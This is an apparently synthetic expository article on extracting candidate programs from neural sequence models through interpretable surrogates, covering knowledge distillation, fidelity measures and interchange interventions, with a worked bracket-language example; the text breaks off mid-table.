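# Extracting candidate programs from black-box sequence models with interpretable surrogates

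## Surrogates, teachers and candidate programs

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a string of symbols, such as the words of a sentence or the characters of a formula, and produces an output that depends on their order. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Training does not produce a description of the method the network ends up using. In program extraction, researchers try to obtain this description indirectly. They build a second, transparent model that imitates the network, read an explicit algorithm from that model, and then check how well the algorithm accounts for the network.

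A surrogate is an interpretable model that imitates the network under study, called the target model. It can be a decision tree, a table of states, a piece of code, or a network with so few active connections that a person can trace them. Researchers often build surrogates by knowledge distillation, in which a student model is trained to reproduce the outputs of the target, or teacher, on a set of inputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) uses "distillation" more broadly, for any replacement of a complicated model by a simpler one that approximates it.

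A candidate program is the algorithm that a researcher reads from a surrogate, and it is a hypothesis about what the target runs. Fidelity measures how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs agree with the target's on a stated set of inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the surrogate's internal steps correspond to steps that cause the target's outputs. A surrogate can have high fidelity but very little mechanistic faithfulness, which accounts for much of the difficulty of the subject.

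### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent neural network processes one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, write the simplest version as

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here xₜ encodes the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous symbol, W, U and b are learned weights, and σ maps each number into a fixed range. Another learned map turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next symbol. Everything the network retains about the past must fit into hₜ. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control how much of the memory to keep, overwrite and pass on. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) describes the LSTM as the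 most common variant in practice.

A computer stores each hidden unit in a fixed number of bits. Hewitt and colleagues point out that with d units of p bits each, the hidden state can take at most 2^(dp) values. Every such network is therefore already a finite-state machine, a program with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads each symbol. But for 100 units of 16 bits the bound is 2^1600 states, which is far too many to help anyone understand the network. A machine that did the same job with only a handful of states would be useful.

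A transformer processes all the positions of a string in parallel. Each symbol starts as a vector, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel that carries information between layers. Apart from some rescaling, the stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention heads and MLP.

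Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it may draw on. It converts the match between query and key into a weight, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) singles out this additive structure as the reason transformers lend themselves to analysis, because it lets researchers separate each component's contribution. Even when separated, a contribution may still be hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues studied only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and reported much less success with MLPs.

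### The bracket language

Strings of brackets make a convenient test case because it is easy to see what a correct algorithm must track. The depth of a string at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In a balanced string, the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. Hewitt and colleagues define a family of languages, Dyck-(k,m), with k types of bracket and a depth of at most m. They chose the bound to reflect human language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) studies the same kind of language for transformers.

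The running example has one type of bracket and a maximum depth of two. The string `(()())` belongs to it, `((()))` goes too deep, and `())(` closes a bracket that nobody opened. A general bracket language calls for a stack, a memory of which brackets are still open. With a single type of bracket a counter is enough, and a network trained on the task might have learned something like this:

```python
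def accepts(string):
    depth = 0
    for symbol in string:
        depth += 1 if symbol == "(" else -1
        if depth < 0 or depth > 2:
            return False
    return depth == 0
```

The program needs only three working states, one for each permitted depth, and a state for rejection.

| Depth so far | After `(` | After `)` | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | reject | `(` or the end of the string |
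| 1 | 2 | 0 | `(` or `)` |
| 2 | reject | 1 | `)` |

The last column matters because many sequence models never classify a whole string. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish acceptors, which read a string and then output whether it belongs to the language, from generators, which output at each step which symbols can follow. The same depth counter yields predictions for both. A generator that implements it should assign very low probability to a closing bracket at depth 0 and to an opening bracket at depth 2.

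If a recurrent network implements the loop, its hidden states after `(`, `()(` and `(()` should be interchangeable in every way that affects the output, because all three strings leave the depth at 1. A transformer has no counter to carry from one symbol to the next, but it could accept exactly the same strings by computing in parallel. An attention head that weights all the symbols so far equally, with +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, computes the depth divided by the number of symbols. An MLP with information about the position could then check that value against the limits, at every position at once.

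### What a researcher can observe

A researcher's access to the target determines which of these predictions they can test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three levels. Black-box access lets testers send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations (the intermediate values a network computes on a given input) or the exact probabilities of output symbols. White-box access lets them see all activations and gradients and retrain the model.

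The labels are not standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists full activations under white-box access, together with weights and architecture. For program extraction it is simpler to name what the researcher has: outputs only, outputs with activations, or the full weights. Outputs alone can support a claim about behaviour. With recorded activations, a researcher can also compare the surrogate's internal values with the target's. A causal claim about the network's steps requires experiments in which the researcher changes an internal value and reruns the network to observe the effect on the output, which is possible with the full weights.

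"Black box" also has a looser meaning: a network whose algorithm nobody knows, even if every activation can be recorded. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, use the term for recurrent networks that they had trained themselves and whose every weight they could inspect. The phrase "black-box sequence model" has this looser meaning.

### The working cycle

In practice the work is iterative. The researcher fits a surrogate to the target, reads a program from it, works out what the program predicts for untested inputs, runs the target on those inputs, and revises the program where its predictions differ from the target's outputs.

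Suppose a surrogate for a bracket classifier yields the rule "accept any string that starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds". This rule agrees with the depth counter on every string of one, two or three brackets, and on 15 of the 16 strings of four. The exception is `())(`, which the rule accepts and the counter rejects. An input on which two candidate programs give different outputs is called a discriminating input, and running the target on it eliminates at least one of them. Here, the simple rule is wrong if the target rejects the string, and the depth counter is wrong if the target accepts it. The counter would then be wrong as an account of this network, however well it describes the language, because a candidate program has to reproduce the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

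Such near-ties are common beyond brackets. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that models with almost identical predictive performance often rely on different features, a phenomenon Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. A good score on a random sample of inputs is therefore weak evidence for one particular program.

### From decision trees to distillation

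In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network to build a readable copy of it as a decision tree. An ordinary tree learner splits a fixed set of examples at each branch, so it chooses its lower branches from very few examples. TREPAN avoids this by using the network as an oracle to label new inputs. To choose the test at a node, it generates inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, drawing feature values from their distribution in the training data. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 instances before choosing each test.

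TREPAN scores each node by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the rate at which the tree and the network disagree there, and expands the highest-scoring node first. It stops expanding a node once the node's inputs almost certainly belong to one class, and stops growing the whole tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

They tried it on four datasets: heart disease, votes in the US Congress, and two for recognising stretches of DNA. The trees gave the same answer as their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. On the heart data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the extracted tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm grew directly from the data. On one of the DNA tasks, the tree gave the correct label for 87.6% of the examples but the network's label for only 85.7%, which shows why accuracy and fidelity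 need to be measured separately.

TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, and its trees don't describe the network's hidden units. The trees also require a fixed list of features. A tree that tests brackets one by one can only cover strings up to a fixed length, while the loop in the depth counter covers strings of any length. In the same decade, researchers extracted finite-state machines rather than trees from recurrent networks, which Barez and colleagues see as a precedent for today's studies of circuits in language models.

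Copying models to save storage and computing power developed separately. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles of models into smaller, faster ones for devices with limited resources, such as hearing aids. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its present name, distillation, and trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities. They argued that people too readily equate a network's knowledge with its weights, and proposed treating it as a mapping from inputs to outputs. This is the right view for deployment, where any student with the same mapping will do, but it leaves out the steps between input and output that a candidate program describes. According to *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), the use of compression for interpretability came later.

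### How much of the target a surrogate covers

TREPAN's trees and the depth counter are surrogates for whole models, but a surrogate can also replace a single component and leave the rest of the network running. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes replacing a transformer's MLP layers with transcoders, sparse networks trained to perform the same computation in a form that is easier to interpret. MLP layers are hard to interpret because they spread a very large number of concepts over a limited number of neurons. Such a replacement explains only one part of the model, and researchers must still combine that explanation with explanations of the other parts to get a program.

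A surrogate can be narrower still and imitate the model only near one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method of this type. To explain why a classifier put a text in some category, LIME deletes words at random, records the classifier's output on each altered version, gives more weight to versions close to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model shows which words pushed the prediction toward or away from that category. In one example, LIME showed that a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

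Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a LIME explanation that is faithful around one input need not be faithful elsewhere. Removing any single bracket from `(())` unbalances it, so LIME may well mark all four brackets as important. That is true of this string but gives no rule for handling other strings, so LIME's explanation of a prediction does not provide a general program.

### Verification as a motive

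People want such programs for several reasons. Elhage and colleagues compare their work to turning compiled software back into source code, and hope it will help explain safety problems in models and perhaps anticipate new ones. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, are more ambitious. They want powerful AI systems to carry mathematical proofs that they meet a specification, but consider the inner workings of language models far too messy for easy formal verification. They therefore propose letting a network discover an algorithm, converting it into ordinary code, proving the code correct, and running the code in place of the network. They write, "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." Neural networks learn well because small changes to their weights have smooth, measurable effects, but on this view the network is no longer needed once it has found a good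 method.

A short proof shows that the depth counter accepts a string of any length only if the depth stays between 0 and 2 and ends at 0, whereas tests of a network cover only finitely many strings. The proof carries over to the network only if the network and the program agree on all inputs. When the program replaces the network, agreement no longer matters, but the program must still meet the specification. The proof also requires a written specification, which is easy to produce for brackets and much harder for most of what people ask of a language model.

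Tegmark and Omohundro's aim thus allows the extracted program to work differently from the network it came from. In one of their challenge problems, a network learns to sort lists from examples produced by a known algorithm, such as Quicksort, and the task is to recover that algorithm "or an equivalent one" from the network. Pairs of unsorted and sorted lists do not favour Quicksort over any other correct method, so the network may well have learned a different one. Which method it learned hardly matters for safe execution, but it is what someone studying how the network sorts wants to know.

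Michaud and colleagues took what they call a modest first step in this programme with an automated method that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. The method produced a fully accurate program for 32 of the 62 simple algorithmic tasks in a benchmark.

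## Matching the outputs

Knowledge distillation in its basic form uses only the target's outputs, so it works even on a model that a researcher can only query.

### Soft targets and temperature

A network that chooses among several options first computes a score, or logit, for each. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. The teacher's full set of probabilities, the soft targets, contains more information than its top choice alone, a hard label, because it also shows how close the teacher came to choosing each of the other options. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which a network assigns a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. The ratio shows that this 2 resembles a 3 more than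 a 7, but numbers that small have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature of both models during distillation and set the student's back to 1 afterwards.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the student's distribution q lies from the teacher's distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence KL(teacher ‖ student) is zero when the teacher's and student's output distributions are identical, and large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher considers likely. Distillation minimises T² · KL(teacher ‖ student), averaged over the inputs, with both distributions at temperature T. Raising the temperature scales the gradients, which are used to adjust the student's weights, by roughly 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues wanted the soft targets, the teacher's probabilities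 at temperature T, to keep the same influence relative to a second term in their loss, which rewards the correct label. Someone who wants to explain the teacher can drop that second term, since the student should copy the teacher's mistakes too.

In this example, a bracket generator has read `()`, so a closing bracket would be illegal next. The student below matches two of the teacher's three logits exactly but sets the third too high.

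| | `(` | End | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Student's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Student, T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Student, T = 4 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At temperature 1 the loss is only 0.009, although the student is seven times as likely as the teacher to produce the illegal bracket. At temperature 4 the divergence is 0.015, and multiplying it by 16 gives a loss of 0.243, about 26 times the loss for the same mistake at temperature 1.

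At very high temperatures, the method amounts to minimising the squared differences between the two models' logits, after each set is shifted to average zero. Every option then matters equally, however unlikely, which can waste a small student's limited capacity. When Hinton and colleagues cut a digit-recognising student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, whereas students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8.

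Soft targets can carry a lot of information that correct labels don't. In the same experiments, the teacher made 67 errors on the test digits, a smaller network trained only on the correct labels made 146, and one that also learned from the teacher's soft targets made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. This left the student with an overall bias against answering "3", but after they corrected that bias by changing a single number, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s entirely from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

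Some models output only symbols, not their probabilities. A researcher can still pursue the same objective using more samples, because minimising the divergence at temperature 1 is equivalent to fitting the student by maximum likelihood to outputs drawn from the teacher, as Yaşar (2026) notes in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Researchers usually report fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which teacher and student have the same first choice. Average KL divergence also accounts for the other options. In the bracket example, top-1 agreement is perfect, so the student's error shows up only in the divergence.

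Accuracy, by contrast, compares a model with the correct answers. Two accurate models can agree often even when neither has copied the other. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) imagine three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70% because both are often right. As a control, they also trained students on a different teacher and measured how well these students agreed with the original teacher. They often agreed with it nearly as well as its own student did.

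Yaşar's results show that the measures can be only loosely connected. Across four pairs of image networks and two methods of distillation, the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training ranged from −0.08 to +0.21 percentage points, but agreement stayed between 95.3% and 95.5%. The KL divergence did vary, from 0.14–0.19 for students that had learned to match the teacher's intermediate activations to 0.21–0.28 for those that had learned from its outputs.

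### Which inputs?

A fidelity score also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty brackets, the depth counter, with its limit of two, accepts 512. A surrogate that rejects everything therefore agrees with the counter on 99.95% of random strings, but on only 50% of a test set in which half the strings are valid.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines fidelity under a stated distribution of inputs and compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to the reference's error, both measured against the target model. A surrogate that rejects every string has zero skill if the reference also rejects every string.

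Burger also shows that an average error can hide a poor fit near the point of interest. The target was a small neural network that separated two classes of points in a plane. Burger chose 50 points near its decision boundary, fitted a simple logistic model around each, and measured the mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities. This error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the chosen point, and skill fell from 0.742 to 0.258. Only about 4% of the sampled inputs lay that close, so they barely affected the average. Such an average also doesn't measure the error on inputs unlike any in the sample.

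### Whole sequences

Small error rates add up over a sequence. If a student agrees with its teacher on 99% of symbols and the disagreements are independent, it matches an entire 100-symbol string with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To match 90% of such strings, it would need to agree on about 99.9% of symbols.

In practice, disagreements are seldom independent. With an average per-symbol agreement of 99%, no strings match completely if every string contains one error, but 99% match if all the errors fall in one string out of a hundred. A student that miscounts the depth once will probably stay wrong for the rest of the string, so its errors will cluster. When two models generate their own text, a single different choice means they continue from different text. A per-symbol score on fixed text doesn't capture this, and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) measures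 fidelity on complete generated responses instead.

### Students that could have matched

Stanton and colleagues tested whether a large enough student copies its teacher almost perfectly. They used the most favourable case, where the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy exists because the student could have the teacher's own weights.

"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" reports that a student network can closely match its teacher on an easy task. A small network was trained on 200 handwritten digits, then distilled into a second network with the same architecture using a far larger set of images. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. The paper then tested ResNet-56, a much deeper image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Adding up to 50,000 artificial images to the distillation set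 raised agreement, but it stayed below 80%.

With the smaller set, the student was more accurate than its teacher, but it lost this advantage as its fidelity rose. A student that matches all of its teacher's outputs has the same accuracy, so it can only be more accurate if some of its outputs differ. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and therefore clearly better than any single one, students with higher fidelity were slightly more accurate.

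Doubling the students' depth raised agreement by only two to three percentage points. Text models had the same problem. LSTM students distilled to classify film reviews agreed with a single LSTM teacher on 86.5% of test reviews and with an ensemble of five on 90.8%.

Stanton and colleagues considered two main explanations. One is that the distillation data do not determine how the student should behave on other inputs. Better data improved agreement, but not nearly enough for the student to match the teacher. Of the many ways they tried to vary the images, blending pairs worked best, reaching 86% agreement with an ensemble of five, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. They also split the training set in two and trained the teacher on one half. Students distilled on the other half copied the teacher more closely than students distilled on the half used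 to train it, but the best agreement was still only about 85%.

The other explanation is that training fails to find the copy. The evidence for this is stronger, because students disagreed with their teachers even on the images used for distillation. Agreement on those images was 95% with the 50,000 artificial images and 60% with three kinds of distortion combined. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, increasing training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%.

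They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, the student matched the teacher almost perfectly. A good solution therefore existed, but ordinary training could not reach it from a random start. More varied data specify the teacher's function more precisely but also make it harder to fit.

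### Dataset size and written reasoning

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data given to the student but kept the teacher the same. They trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the correct labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the student trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and the distilled student scored about 25 points higher. With all the data, the difference was about 2 points. Unlike Stanton and colleagues, they found that greater fidelity came with larger gains in accuracy.

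In one set of experiments, students saw up to twenty times as many images as the teacher had. Their agreement with the teacher converged to the same value on training images and new images, but that value was below 100% even when the student was larger than the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the training settings for these runs, and that mismatched architectures may account for part of the gap. The results still fit the optimisation explanation, because more data removed the difference between training and new images without removing the disagreement with the teacher.

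For language models, another question is whether a student reaches its answers in the same way as its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of the Qwen and LLaMA families into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of their three methods trains the student partly on text it has generated itself, so that it also practises continuing from its own mistakes. They measured agreement on final answers, and "reasoning fidelity" using BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording between written solutions.

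Distillation improved both measures, often modestly. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a half-billion-parameter one as the student, distillation raised agreement on simple addition and subtraction problems to 81.8%, from 71.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning fidelity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 47.3% to 51.4%. Students whose solutions resembled the teacher's were no more likely to be right, since the rank correlation between reasoning fidelity and performance lay between −0.25 and 0.01 across six sets of mathematics problems. For example, one student followed its teacher's steps but computed 28 × 4 as 56, while another got the correct answer by entirely different steps.

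These scores compare pieces of text. Similar wording doesn't show that the two networks performed similar computations, and a student that uses the teacher's method can describe it in different words. Written reasoning only gives a researcher more output to compare.

### When the student's language is too small

Stanton and colleagues could rule out limited capacity as the cause of disagreement because their students were as large as their teachers. Transparent students are usually far smaller. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) limited its decision trees to a depth of ten because deeper trees are too hard for people to understand. Such a tree may disagree with its teacher because training went badly or because no tree of that size can compute the teacher's function.

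A standard decomposition separates the possible causes. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) divides a model's excess error into three parts, which carry over to surrogates as follows:

- Approximation error is the disagreement that remains for the best surrogate the chosen language can express.
- Estimation error comes from fitting the surrogate to a finite sample of the teacher's outputs.
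- Optimisation error comes from failing to find the best fit to that sample.

Estimation error is the easiest to reduce, because a researcher can usually have the teacher label more inputs, as TREPAN does. *Approximation Trees* (2018) recommends adding labeled examples until the tree's structure is stable, and warns that a tree grown from too few may reflect the sample more than the teacher. If the surrogate still disagrees with the teacher on the inputs used to fit it, a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

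A researcher can separate the other two by making the surrogate larger. If fidelity climbs steadily with each extra level of a tree or state of an automaton, the smaller versions were probably too limited. If fidelity stays flat, the training may be at fault, or the language may be wrong at any size. It also helps to run a positive control by applying the same procedure to a teacher whose function the language can certainly express. Boix-Adserà trained deep networks to compute known decision trees, then extracted trees from them with a method that also uses the networks' internal activations. If a procedure fails such a test, its results on a real target aren't very informative.

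For very small languages, exhaustive search removes optimisation error. A computer can try all 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576 ways to connect four states over two bracket symbols and choose which ones accept. If the best machine still disagrees with the teacher on a large sample, four states are not enough.

Sometimes the teacher's outputs show directly how large an automaton must be. The test uses a Hankel matrix, a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. Each entry is the teacher's output on the two joined together. Part of the table for the depth counter, with 1 for acceptance, looks like this:

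| Beginning | Nothing added | Add `)` | Add `))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `((` | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank of the table is the number of independent rows, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Here it is three. A weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with numbers attached to its transitions, needs at least as many states as the rank, so no two-state version can reproduce the counter. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) explains that a weighted automaton can compute a function if and only if the rank of the full, infinite table is finite. If the teacher accepted brackets nested to any depth, the diagonal of ones would never end and no finite automaton would match it on all strings. Small irregularities in a real network's outputs make nearly every row independent, so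 in practice one looks for the number of rows that account for most of the variation.

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for decision trees. They ask how deep a tree must be to approximate a given function when each branch applies a test from some simple class, and they show that there are only three possibilities. Either there are inputs on which every such tree fails, or trees can come as close as desired but with no general limit on their depth, or one fixed depth is enough for every distribution of inputs and every level of accuracy. For the depth counter, trees that test one bracket at a time fall in the second case, since they can handle any given length but must keep growing as the strings get longer. If a tree deepens every time the inputs get harder, that is a sign that the surrogate is written in the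 wrong language.

The choice of language also affects how much data a researcher needs. Boix-Adserà proves that when the language can express every possible teacher to any desired accuracy, the number of examples needed for error ε with failure probability δ grows as log(1/δ)/ε. For 1% error and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 300 examples, up to a constant factor. When the language can only approximate the teacher, finding the best approximation may take many more examples, and for some languages no finite number is enough. The bound does not guarantee that any practical algorithm will find the surrogate.

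### Whether an imperfect copy is enough

A surrogate arguably needn't be a perfect copy if its purpose is to suggest a hypothesis. Suppose an automaton agrees with a bracket network on 90% of strings because a few of its transitions are wrong, but its main states clearly track the depth. A researcher can write a program that counts depth, discard the automaton, and test the program against the network directly. The surrogate's fidelity then no longer matters, and the program may well fit the network better than the surrogate did.

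This works only if the later test can catch the errors that the surrogate let through. For example, a counter with a depth limit of two and one with a limit of three disagree on only 0.35% of random strings of twenty brackets, so a surrogate with 99% fidelity could have come from a network that implements either. Testing the program on more random strings may not help, because about half of all samples of 200 contain no string on which the two counters differ. The researcher has to deliberately construct strings that reach depth three.

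The reply also fails if the surrogate's language excludes the right program. Testing will then reject one candidate after another, because refitting only produces more programs in the same language. The reply is weak if the surrogate changes substantially with each new sample, because the hypothesis then depends more on the sample than on the network. It does not apply when nobody runs the separate test. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) proposes using the tree in place of the network, and acknowledges that it "works in a completely different way". The tree can explain its own decisions, but if someone presents it as an account of the network, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation.

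## Matching the internals

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, so a researcher can't distinguish them by their outputs alone. Suppose one bracket network stores the current depth in its hidden state, while another stores the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far and subtracts the second from the first to produce its output. The first network is in the same state after `(` and after `()(`, but the second stores 1 and 0 after `(` and 2 and 1 after `()(`.

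Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much the hidden states can vary without changing the outputs in a very simple network, one with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. Its hidden state is h = W₁x and its output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden state to Qh, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹Q cancels. The network can also encode information about the input that the task doesn't need. Braun and colleagues found weights that solve a small classification task perfectly while the hidden states, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. They then reshaped the hidden states of a nonlinear digit-recognising network in a similar way without changing its predicted label for any training image.

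Trained networks are probably less arbitrary than this. Braun and colleagues prove that if small random errors disturb the weights of the linear network, the solutions with the lowest expected loss all share one pattern of similarities between hidden states, and the training data determine that pattern. They suggest that training methods that favour small weights may have the same effect. Networks can be accurate on new data without sharing this pattern.

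### The hidden-state loss

An obvious remedy is to train the student on the teacher's activations as well as its outputs. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trace the idea to FitNets, a 2015 method for image networks. Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, write the loss for transformers in what is now its usual form:

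L = MSE(H_S W, H_T)

H_S and H_T hold the hidden states of the student and the teacher, with one row for each symbol in the text, and MSE is the mean squared difference. W, the projection, is a learned matrix that maps the student's hidden states into the teacher's space. W is necessary because the student is usually narrower than the teacher, and because the two networks' hidden units have no shared order or scale. A similar learned map, called a bridge, can connect a language model to a sparse surrogate. The researcher also has to choose which layers to compare. Jiao and colleagues write this choice as a function g, where layer m of the student learns from layer g(m) of the teacher.

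The loss is one-sided. If the teacher stores both bracket totals and the student stores only the depth, no projection can recover the totals, so the loss stays above zero. In the reverse case, a projection with weights 1 and −1 computes the depth from the totals and gives a perfect match. A low loss therefore means that the teacher's activations can be predicted from the student's, but the student may store much more information than the teacher.

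Matching activations doesn't guarantee matching outputs. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), students trained only to match the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a perplexity of 83,248 (lower is better), although their training loss fell. Students trained on that model's outputs reached about 18.

Researchers therefore usually combine the two losses, with mixed results. Guigon and colleagues trained students of 123 million and 735 million parameters on the middle-layer activations of a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher from Google's Gemma family. With the same amount of compute, students that first matched activations predicted held-out text slightly better than students trained by output distillation, but showed no consistent gain on other language tests. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026)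 reports a gain of 2–3% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Its students were copies of selected layers of the teacher, so their activations were already in the teacher's format.

### Information the output ignores

The student can also satisfy the loss with information that its own output never uses, which is a more serious weakness for someone who wants to explain the teacher. Braun and colleagues describe an extreme case, the nuisance neuron, which has arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it can track anything without affecting the output.

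A bracket student could have one unit that tracks the depth and feeds the projection, while its other units store a list of the training strings and the symbols that may follow each. If only these other units feed the output, both losses can still be zero on the training data. A researcher who examines the depth unit would wrongly conclude that the student produces its output by counting brackets.

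Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. Linear probes, simple models fitted to the activations, could recover the nesting depth. But on the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions the depth probes had found didn't reduce accuracy. The networks relied instead on an attention head that attended from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

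In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) found the opposite. Deleting the main depth direction reduced the share of strings predicted without error to almost zero, while deleting random directions had no effect. The tasks probably explain the difference. Singh's networks only had to keep a separate count for each type of bracket. Sharma and colleagues scored whether the network closed a distant bracket with the right type, which can't be determined from depth alone. Singh also edited only the final hidden states, just before the output layer, so the result concerns what that layer uses, not how the network computed the depth. A probe could find the depth in both experiments, but the deletions were needed to test whether the network used it.

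### The interchange intervention

Deleting information can show that a network depends on it. To find out how the network uses the information, a researcher can replace it with a different value and check whether the output changes accordingly. An interchange intervention does this by running the network on one input, the base, while setting a chosen internal part to the value it has when the network runs on another input, the source.

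Take a recurrent bracket network and the part of its hidden state that seems to hold the depth:

1. Run the network on the source `((` and record that part, which should stand for a depth of 2.
2. Run the network on the base `(`, where the same part should stand for 1, and overwrite it with the recorded value.
3. Feed in `)` and read the output.

Without the swap, the network has read `()` and should allow the string to end. If the network uses the swapped part as its depth, it now subtracts 1 from 2 and treats one bracket as still open. An acceptor then rejects the string if it ends here, and a generator predicts another bracket. Since the symbols that followed the base contain no unclosed bracket, this output must come from the swapped value. As a control, the researcher can use `()(` as the source. Its depth is 1, the same as the base's, so the swap should change nothing.

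The test is informative only if it replaces part of the hidden state and keeps the rest from the base. Replacing the entire hidden state of a recurrent network would always produce the output for `(()`, whatever method the network uses, because the hidden state is all it retains of the past.

The same swap exposes the student with the memorised list. Suppose the teacher is a generator with the probabilities below, and the researcher swaps the depth unit in each model.

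| | `(` | End | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|
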